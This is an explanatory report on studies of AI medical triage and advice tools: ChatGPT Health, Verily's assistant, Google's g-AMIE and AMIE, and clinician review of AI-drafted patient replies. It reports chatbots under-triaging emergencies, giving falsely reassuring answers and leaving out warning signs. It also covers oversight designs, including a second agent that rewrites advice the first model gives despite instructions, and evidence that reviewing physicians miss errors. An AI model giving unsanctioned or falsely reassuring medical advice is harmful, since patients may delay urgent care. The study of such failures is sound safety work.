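The explanations that came with the wrong advice show that a lack of medical knowledge alone did not cause the errors. For the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then gave reasons to wait, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In the diabetic case, it named the right condition but still recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. A patient who checked the facts in these answers would have found them mostly correct.

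Adding blood test results and vital signs raised the tool's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but didn't improve it in the emergencies. All five mistakes about the patient with diabetes came in the version with laboratory results, where the tool cited normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. When given only symptoms, it sent that patient to the emergency department every time. Sixteen answers per version are too few to be sure of a pattern, but they suggest that giving a chatbot access to a patient's records won't always make its advice safer.

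### Reassuring friends and suicidal messages

Some versions of each case included a remark from a friend or relative, such as "it's nothing serious". In cases where physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, these remarks raised the share of answers that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

That ratio makes the effect sound more harmful than it was. Of the 32 answers that changed after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Changes also went in both directions. Counting those with and without remarks, only 21 of 40 were towards less urgent care. In the cases with one correct answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

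Race, sex and obstacles to getting care had no significant effect either, but the study couldn't rule out large differences. Its results were consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard for suicidal users, a "Help is available" banner that links to the US crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven patients, using 16 variants of each case with medical findings and 16 without. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal blood results.

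Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the supplement support a weaker claim. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had a method in mind, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to those who didn't. The rates are nearly the same, though patients with a method in mind should have seen the banner much more often. It never appeared for four of the seven patients.

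Replies without the banner still addressed the problem. All 32 replies to the 27-year-old advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But someone having these thoughts at two in the morning may need a number to ring straight away, and users can't tell when the banner will fail to appear.

### Was the test fair to ChatGPT Health?

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. A spokesperson also said that the tool is meant for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of users had access, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The point about limited access no longer holds, because OpenAI opened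 the health mode to US adults in July.

Mount Sinai had said that about 40 million people used ChatGPT Health each day. The two figures conflict unless they measure different things, and the larger one probably includes everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

The complaint about follow-up questions is stronger. The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, state its confidence as a percentage, and choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this turns graded advice into a multiple-choice task, on which language models behave differently. One of the wrong answers in the diabetic case included useful advice to seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted, but the researchers scored only the letter C.

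*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* also reports a partial replication with more natural messages. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the models triaged the diabetic emergency correctly every time. In the cases prone to failure, forcing the models to answer with a letter was a strong cause of error. In models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, features linked to medical content were active while the models processed the case, whatever the answer format, but inactive when they chose a letter.

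This shows that the 52% under-triage rate partly reflects the exam format, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the tool. The diabetic case contributed only 5 of the 33 errors, so correcting all five would still have left 44% under-triage in the original test. The 6.4-point gain is also small compared with the errors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found at either end of their scale.

The critics and the researchers disagree about which way the test format biases the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would get worse advice because they leave out symptoms that the test cases state clearly. The critics expect a natural conversation to produce better advice because the tool can ask questions. Both could be right, and the net effect depends on how often the tool asks the right question and how well the patient answers. Researchers need real people to type the messages to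 measure that, so rewriting the prompt isn't enough. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

### Verily's test with simulated patients

Verily, a health technology company, tried to solve part of this problem by simulating the patients. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026), Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues tested the company's Personal Health Assistant, which questions the user and then recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The version they tested ran on GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. All the researchers worked for Verily and held shares in it, though they reported results unfavourable to the product.

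The researchers built the cases from a handbook of telephone triage protocols for nurses. A second AI system played the patient and revealed details only in response to the assistant's questions. Up to five physicians judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice. Their most common judgement counted as the correct answer, and ties generally went to the more urgent option. This left 772 cases, 770 with a usable answer.

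Verily set a limit in advance for each kind of error. The assistant would pass only if the top of the confidence interval fell below that limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Limit | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% | No |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% | No |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% | Yes |

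The assistant told 27 of the 28 under-triaged urgent patients to arrange a non-urgent appointment and the other to stay at home. Nearly all the mistakes came in cases that the physicians found difficult. The assistant under-triaged only 3 of the 312 cases that every physician called urgent, but 25 of the other 94 urgent cases, or 27%. Some of those 25 may not be errors, since at least one physician on the panel hadn't called the case urgent either. But patients with unclear symptoms are also the most likely to ask for advice.

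The 6.9% figure applies to urgent cases, which made up more than half of this test but would be much rarer among ordinary users. If 3% of users had an urgent problem, the assistant would wrongly steer about 2 in every 1,000 users away from immediate care, close to the one in 500 in the earlier table.

Testing with simulated patients makes some parts of the task look easier than they are with real ones. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real people leave things out, use unexpected words and change their story, and that synthetic cases may contain too many typical presentations. Every simulated patient also came with a detailed medical history that included an encounter with a clinician in the past year, a record many young adults would not have.

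In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the participants. The simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care either right every time or wrong every time. Their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do on the level of care, and didn't predict at all how they would do on conditions. Verily used a different simulator, and clinicians found its conversations consistent with the underlying cases, but that consistency is also a limitation because real patients are often inconsistent.

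A simulation also can't show what a patient does after reading the advice. The Oxford participants dropped about half of the relevant conditions after reading it, and Verily's test ended before that step. Patwardhan and colleagues say the product needs more work and a study with real users before broader clinical use.

### Advice on treatment, and what the answers leave out

Errors in treatment advice are harder to score than errors about urgency. Two doctors may recommend different painkillers without either being wrong, so researchers usually ask physicians to rate each answer. Verily did this for the 377 cases in which its assistant hadn't recommended immediate care. Physicians disagreed with its self-care advice in 4.2% of their ratings, with its instructions on when to seek further help in 3.3%, and with its suggested laboratory tests in 14.3%.

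The physicians could see the assistant's advice as they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The 4.2% also isn't a rate of unsafe treatment advice, because the ratings don't separate advice that could hurt somebody from advice that would only waste money, such as an unnecessary blood test.

Unsafe advice can state something wrong, such as double the correct dose, or leave out something the patient needs to know. For example, a chatbot might correctly recommend ibuprofen for a headache but not mention that a sudden severe headache needs emergency care. Patients have some chance of catching a wrong statement, because they can look it up or ask a pharmacist. They are less likely to notice an omission, because everything in the answer is true.

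*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems, using 150 responses from each. Fifty of these concerned high-risk situations.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage, all responses | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
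| Under-triage, high-risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, high-risk | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| Incomplete recognition of warning signs, high-risk | 12% | 22% | 32% |

Each chatbot left out at least one warning sign more often than it made a major safety error. The two measures can overlap, because leaving out a vital warning may itself be a major safety error. Still, someone who checked only for false statements would probably miss much of what was wrong with these answers.

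The differences between the chatbots are less certain than they look. Four errors in 50 responses is an error rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The gap in major safety errors could also be due to chance (P = 0.085). The differences in high-risk under-triage and in recognising warning signs are better supported.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

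Newer models have done better than older ones when researchers describe the patient for them. In 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested several tools on 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 41% of them and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%, compared with 14% for the symptom checker Ada. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory questions, which looks like further progress, though the two studies used different cases and definitions of an error. Newer models have come out since the respiratory test.

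There is much less evidence on whether people can use these models any better. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their figures of 34.5% and 44.2% are for people using models that are now two years old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The tests of ChatGPT Health, Verily's assistant and the three chatbots on breathing problems measured the quality of the advice, but not what people would have decided after reading it.

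SymptomAI, a newer system that researchers described in May 2026, addresses the first half of the communication failure by interviewing users about their symptoms instead of leaving them to decide what to mention. Patwardhan and colleagues' summary of a study with members of the public says that the system's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate when it led the questioning than when users led the chat. So even with a recent system, users don't supply everything the software needs when they lead the chat, and better questions recover some of it.

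That result concerns only diagnoses, and a tool can name the right condition but give the wrong advice about urgency, as ChatGPT Health did with the diabetic patient. It also doesn't show whether users would choose the right suggestion from the list, which is where the Oxford participants went wrong after their conversations ended. Newer models may well be better at this, for example by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possible conditions, but testing that would require another trial with real people.

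## Can an AI take the history and leave the advice to a clinician?

Software that asks better questions doesn't necessarily give better advice. One response is to let software take the history and leave the advice to a clinician, who would review every recommendation before the patient saw it but wouldn't have to attend the interview.

In July 2025, Google researchers described a system of this kind, called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025). It can question the patient freely but must not give individualized medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to that patient. Under this definition, g-AMIE could explain what a migraine is, but couldn't tell the woman with the headache that she probably has one.

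The researchers left diagnosis and treatment to clinicians because these are regulated activities for which a licensed professional has to remain accountable. They also modeled the arrangement on how physicians already supervise, to varying degrees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients themselves. K Health, a virtual clinic, works similarly. Its chatbot interviews patients, then licensed clinicians read the transcript and take over.

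### From the first question to the signed message

If the woman with the headache used g-AMIE, her case would go through these steps:

1. Intake. The software asks about her headache, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it knows, and it moves on once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
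2. Testing the possibilities. It now picks questions that would separate the diagnoses on its list, such as how quickly the pain built up.
3. Closing the interview. It reads its summary back to her, asks for corrections, invites questions, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. Writing the note. It produces a SOAP note, a standard format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It then drafts a message telling her the diagnosis and what to do.
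5. Review. A physician reads the case, edits the note and the message, and either authorizes the message or arranges a follow-up consultation to speak to her directly.

During the first three steps, a second AI agent checks every reply for individualized advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues doubted that instructing the first agent to avoid advice would be enough, because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give them. If the second agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the chat doesn't stall. When one patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

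The physician works in a "clinician cockpit," which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript beside the note and the draft message, so the physician can check any statement in the note against what the patient typed.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played 60 patients by text chat. Each actor played the same patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without being told who had done the interview, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

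| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message authorized, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Review improved the list of diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

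g-AMIE and the physicians mostly followed the ban on advice. The raters found borderline remarks in a tenth of g-AMIE's interviews but no definite advice, while they found definite advice in 15% of the physicians' interviews. Before any reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a patient that it was important to adjust the dose of her epilepsy medicine.

The final decisions were better with g-AMIE than with the clinicians, but raters still judged the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician hadn't edited the message properly, and in 6.7% that there was too little information to send one. The plans were also much weaker than the diagnoses. According to an automated scorer, g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the next steps that the scenarios called for, compared with 32.9% and 34.1% for the two groups of clinicians.

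Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller because typing to a patient is probably slower than talking. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer, and they found the reading and editing hard work.

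### Did the physician's review help?

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections, most often the plan. They added tests, recommended more urgent care and removed invented details. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The physician could catch the omission by reading the transcript, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected this kind of mistake.

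But independent raters thought the edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The harm that reviewers add is the term r in the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile.

Some of this may be an artefact. A list that is already right most of the time has more room to get worse than better. The diagnosis ratings also don't count useful warnings about when to seek help. The reviewers had no training in the task, and Vedadi and colleagues expect that training would improve the results. Still, the case for this design depends on the physician's review, and the trial provides no good evidence that review made the diagnoses more accurate.

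### An unfamiliar task for the clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the comparison between g-AMIE and clinicians as a contest, although g-AMIE's results look impressive. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and primary care physicians normally share their thinking with the patient during the consultation. The trial asked clinicians to suppress these habits while consulting by text, without practice. The researchers call the workflow "AI-centric" and say that it probably underestimates what the clinicians can do. The early-career physicians did worse than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants on most measures, perhaps because the task suited them so badly.

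The trial has other limits. Actors following a script played the patients, and the 60 cases had known answers and don't represent the mix in an ordinary clinic. A single rater judged whether each interview contained advice, which is often debatable. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

The trial shows that software can take a reasonably thorough history while following a rule against giving advice. A trial that let clinicians work in their usual way would be a fairer test of whether the software takes better histories than they do.

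### AMIE with real patients in Boston

On 8 October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of AMIE with real patients, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. In this Boston study, which Brodeur and colleagues had released as a preprint in March, a physician watched AMIE interview each patient before an urgent appointment.

At the end of the chat, the Boston version of AMIE gave real patients a list of possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps, worded as things to discuss with their clinician. The other study tested a ban on such advice, but with actors. Neither study shows what happens when real patients use a system that takes the history and leaves the advice to a clinician.

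The Boston patients were also a selected group. Besides emergencies, the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English listed as their main language. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

Seven physicians took turns as supervisors. None had to stop a chat under the preset rules, which covered danger, distress and a patient's request to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to check that the supervision worked, then continued without changing the protocol.

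Supervisors stopped no chats, but the AI still made errors. In the published version of the study, supervisors flagged one hallucination and gave clinical clarification in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* says supervisors added missing clinical information in those five cases. If these were six separate chats, supervisors corrected or added something in about 6% of all chats, though with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 13%.

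The March preprint reports only three remarks by supervisors. In one, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. At least two of the three concerned urgency.

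### How often AMIE had the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and somewhere in a list of up to seven in 90%. But a patient with seven possibilities to choose from doesn't know which is right, and the Oxford participants did badly choosing from an average of about two.

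The reference diagnosis also wasn't entirely independent of AMIE. The treating clinicians had received AMIE's transcript, including its suggestions, and the three physicians read records that included those clinicians' conclusions. No diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so if AMIE's suggestions influenced the clinician, agreement would look better than it should. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower in the test-confirmed cases, though not significantly.

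Neither the patients nor their treating clinicians saw AMIE's management plans. Blinded physicians rated these plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript.

Clinicians completed surveys after 60 of the visits. In 16, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. They found it helpful in 33 of the other 44 and thought it may have changed what they did in 25. One clinician rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed lymphoma, a cancer, which may have made the patient anxious. Under g-AMIE's rules, a physician would have decided whether to mention lymphoma.

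Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved visits. Alphabet funded this study too. Google will next run a US-wide trial comparing visits with and without AMIE, according to Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*.

The researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", quoted in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told the station that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

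### What zero stops in 98 conversations can rule out

Suppose that a share p of all such conversations would need a safety stop. The chance of seeing none in 98 is then (1 − p)^98. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 3.0%

Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same answer. The study is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but it can't distinguish between lower rates. At 3%, a service that handled 10,000 conversations would need 300 stops.

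A study of this size could easily have missed rarer dangers. If 1% of conversations needed a stop, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 98 did. By the earlier estimate, Verily's assistant might wrongly steer about 2 in 1,000 users away from immediate care. At that rate, a study of 98 conversations would include no such case 82% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

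The 3% upper bound also depends on treating all 98 conversations as tests of the same system. After 50 conversations, the team switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model because replies had become slow. They expected little loss in quality, but the upper bound for each model alone is about 6%.

The bound applies only to patients like these, under these conditions. The study included no emergencies, so it can't show how often AMIE would miss one. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think may have made them less likely to challenge the chatbot with things they had read online.

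### An emergency in the queue

Suppose the woman with the headache has a bleed and tells g-AMIE that the pain reached full force within a minute. The software may well flag the danger at the top of the note. But "go to the emergency department now" is a management recommendation tailored to her, and the published definition of individualized advice makes no exception for emergencies. If the system applies the rule literally, it tells her only that a physician will receive the transcript, and she stays at home. If a reviewer opens the note two hours later, even the correct response may come too late.

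As in the earlier table, this message should wait for prior review least often. The trial didn't measure the harm from delay because its patients were actors, whose condition couldn't worsen while they waited. But one of the reviewers' most common edits to the first plan was to recommend more urgent care. Some reviewers also said in interviews that the cockpit gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

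A sensible fix is to let the software send emergency advice at once and alert a clinician at the same time. The software would then do more than take the history, because whenever it didn't send emergency advice, it would be treating the patient as able to wait for the review. The service would need reliable rules for urgent hand-over, and a physician would see any emergency the software missed only after the wait. A service can reduce the risk by having staff screen for emergencies first, as the Boston practice did, or by promising a short review time.

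### Advice in the questions

A patient can also learn a good deal from an interview that contains no advice. In its second phase, g-AMIE chooses questions that help distinguish between possible diagnoses. If it asks the woman whether light hurts her eyes and whether she can bend her neck, she may work out, or find out from a search engine, that it is checking for meningitis. If it asks only about stress and sleep, she may conclude that nothing serious is wrong. The second agent can reword a reply, but it can't easily remove what the choice of question implies.

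One of g-AMIE's borderline remarks shows how small the step from taking a history to giving advice can be. When a patient gave a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE responded that a more detailed log would help, "but for now, that's fine". The remark may have meant only that the interview could continue without the log, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the blood pressure was fine.

Ending the interview with a calm summary and a promise that a physician will be in touch suggests to patients that nothing needs doing tonight. A fixed sentence telling everyone with a headache which symptoms need an ambulance would be general information, so it would not break the rule. It would also counter some of the false reassurance, if patients read it and recognise their own symptoms in it.

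A stricter filter would probably not solve the problem, because a system that never asked revealing questions would take a poor history and give the physician less information. It seems better to accept that the interview affects what patients believe, and to test at the end what they intend to do. The actors in the g-AMIE trial rated empathy and politeness, but nobody measured whether real patients would have gone to hospital, waited or stopped a medicine before the message came.

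### What nobody asked

The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message, all of which depend on the questions the software asked. The physician can catch a misstated answer in the note by checking the transcript, but if the software never asked how fast the headache came on, the physician has to notice that the question is missing. A long, well-organised note makes this harder. Even a careful reader can miss such a gap, and automation bias would make that more likely.

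In the g-AMIE trial, each scenario came with an examining body's list of ten "red flag" symptoms to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%). Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't need to ask about all ten, so the missing third isn't an error rate. But a clinician taking the history can return to an answer that sounds odd, while a reviewer has to arrange a follow-up consultation to do so. Physicians authorized g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases.

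Real patients may want to talk about something other than the reason for the visit in their record. This was true of two people in Boston who had to leave the study during the chat because they met its exclusion criteria, one for pregnancy and one for mental health. AMIE's chats brought out these concerns, but an interview that stuck to the recorded complaint might have missed them, and the reviewer would then have approved sensible advice about the wrong problem.

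The Boston study had two safeguards against this that g-AMIE lacks. The supervisor could question the patient straight after the chat, and did so in the case of the possible emergency. The patient then saw a clinician who could examine them and start again if necessary. Clinicians said AMIE let them spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it, though some supervisors worried that clinicians might settle on AMIE's suggestions too early.

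Both defences use up time that the design is meant to save. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, in addition to the one who sees the patient later. It would take less time to let the reviewer send the patient a question through the software before deciding. The cockpit could also list important questions that the software didn't ask, so that the reviewer doesn't have to spot the gaps unaided. Neither would help much if a reviewer with 50 notes waiting approves them without looking closely.

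## Do clinicians catch the errors in answers they approve?

AI-drafted replies to patient messages are a good test of how closely clinicians check answers, because a clinician approves each reply before it is sent. In one simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Some doctors and investors now argue that once an AI is good enough, human review makes its answers worse.

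### How a drafted reply reaches the patient

When a patient writes through the portal, the software passes the message to a language model, which drafts a reply. Some hospitals also give the model notes from the last visit. The draft appears below the patient's message in the clinician's inbox (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). It goes to the patient only when somebody presses send.

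The person who checks and sends the message isn't always a doctor. A pilot by English and colleagues, one of the 23 studies in the review, included 12 nurses and 14 medical assistants. How much the check helps depends partly on whether that person is trained to judge the message.

Clinicians have to decide what the patient should do before they write a reply themselves, but they can approve an AI draft without ever making that decision.

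### GPT-4 drafts for cancer patients

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of this problem from 2023, when hospitals were starting to connect GPT-4 to their inboxes. The study used 100 invented cases of patients with cancer, each with a message to the clinic. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 messages from scratch. Each then edited GPT-4's drafts for another 26 until the replies were fit to send, without knowing who had written the drafts.

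In the preprint *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), oncologists found 58% of the AI drafts acceptable without edits. But in 11 of their 156 ratings (7.1%) they thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, concluded that such tools require a "doctor in the loop".

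The drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. Replies written from scratch averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. In content, the edited replies were statistically indistinguishable from the drafts but clearly different from the replies doctors wrote unaided. The edited replies contained more education and self-care advice, and less direct action, such as asking the patient to come in or ordering a test. They also contained fewer recommendations to seek urgent care, which is the most worrying change, but the evidence for it is weaker. Some messages had replies from two doctors, and the difference in urgent care recommendations was statistically significant with only one of the two sets of replies.

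The doctors' replies also agreed more when they edited GPT-4's drafts than when they wrote unaided. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be an improvement, since a patient's advice shouldn't depend on which doctor replies, but it could also mean that several doctors were now making the same mistake. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors sometimes adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the draft to help word their own.

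The oncologists made larger changes to the drafts they considered more harmful. They thought a human had written 31% of the drafts, and they made smaller changes to those. Labelling drafts as AI-written might make reviewers more careful, but the oncologists may have guessed "human" when a draft was good.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

A heavily edited draft can still contain the dangerous sentence. A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer leaves in. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area, who each reviewed 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

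- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's diabetic ketoacidosis down to a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated replies that contained four errors. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with a reply about a child who could have died without urgent treatment.

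Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. Counting edits would therefore lead a hospital to overestimate how well its clinicians review drafts.

A catch rate of one error in three is well below the 60% assumed in the earlier worked example. At that rate, reviewing the answer "you can stay at home" would prevent about 4 units of harm, less than the review's own burden of 5.

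The simulation is too small to give a precise catch rate, since five out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 49%. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. Some might have misjudged the same messages without a draft, so the drafts may not have caused every miss. But the physicians weren't aware of doing badly. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

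### Use, editing and time in working clinics

In real clinics, clinicians do not use most drafts. They used 12% to 20% of drafts in three early pilots that Hu and colleagues summarise. In one of these, by Afshar and colleagues, use rose to 36% in a later phase that added nurses, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system until August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) also found that few drafts were used in live pilots and that nearly all needed editing.

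These figures look much better than those from Biro and colleagues' simulation, where more than a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. But they don't show that clinicians catch more errors in practice. Clinicians may discard a draft because it is too long or because they already know what they want to say. If they mostly discard clumsy drafts, they may still send fluent ones that contain dangerous advice.

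The drafts save little time. In a pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, also included in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply, and sent longer replies. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in data from NYU, which reviewing and editing might offset.

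Reading unneeded drafts can also cancel out the time saved. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. That is four unneeded drafts for each message that got a reply, so a clinician who glanced at each one for five seconds would lose the 20 seconds saved.

A larger study from Dartmouth is consistent with this. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the researchers used 146,000 real conversations to measure how closely AI replies matched what physicians would write. The AI replies were often too long, skipped follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Physicians may spend longer editing them than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). However, the amount of text that differs is only a rough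 guide to editing time, because checking one dose can take longer than deleting three paragraphs.

Many clinicians like the drafts anyway. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, reply times didn't change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 80% of the physicians said that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Editing a draft may well be less tiring than starting from a blank page, but it could also be that clinicians are thinking less about the patient.

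Better models will probably leave clinicians less to edit, and so less reason to read closely. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer systems' replies would need much less editing. The study didn't measure editing time or establish that the replies were safe.

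### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias is one reason clinicians miss errors. Clinicians given a draft may only judge whether it seems reasonable, which is easier than working out an answer themselves. Biro and colleagues also suggest that physicians assume the draft agrees with their own view, or stop looking for other diagnoses once they have a plausible one. If a stomach bug could explain a child's symptoms, a busy physician may not ask what else could cause them.

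Clinicians find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues think the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, even though more than one in five contained an error. Dangerous errors could be much rarer in practice. If one draft in 500 is dangerous, a clinician who approves 20 a day will see one about every five working weeks. The clinician may not learn about a missed error, because the patient may go to a different hospital.

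Fluent writing makes bad answers hard to tell from good ones. Sarah Preum, who helped lead the Dartmouth study, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". An unsure colleague will often write hesitantly or ask for a second opinion, but a language model can present wrong advice as calmly and clearly as right advice.

Clinicians, like patients, find omissions hard to spot. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that finding one requires noticing what is missing. To see what was wrong with the reply about the child's stomach bug, the physician had to go back to the parent's message and think of diabetes.

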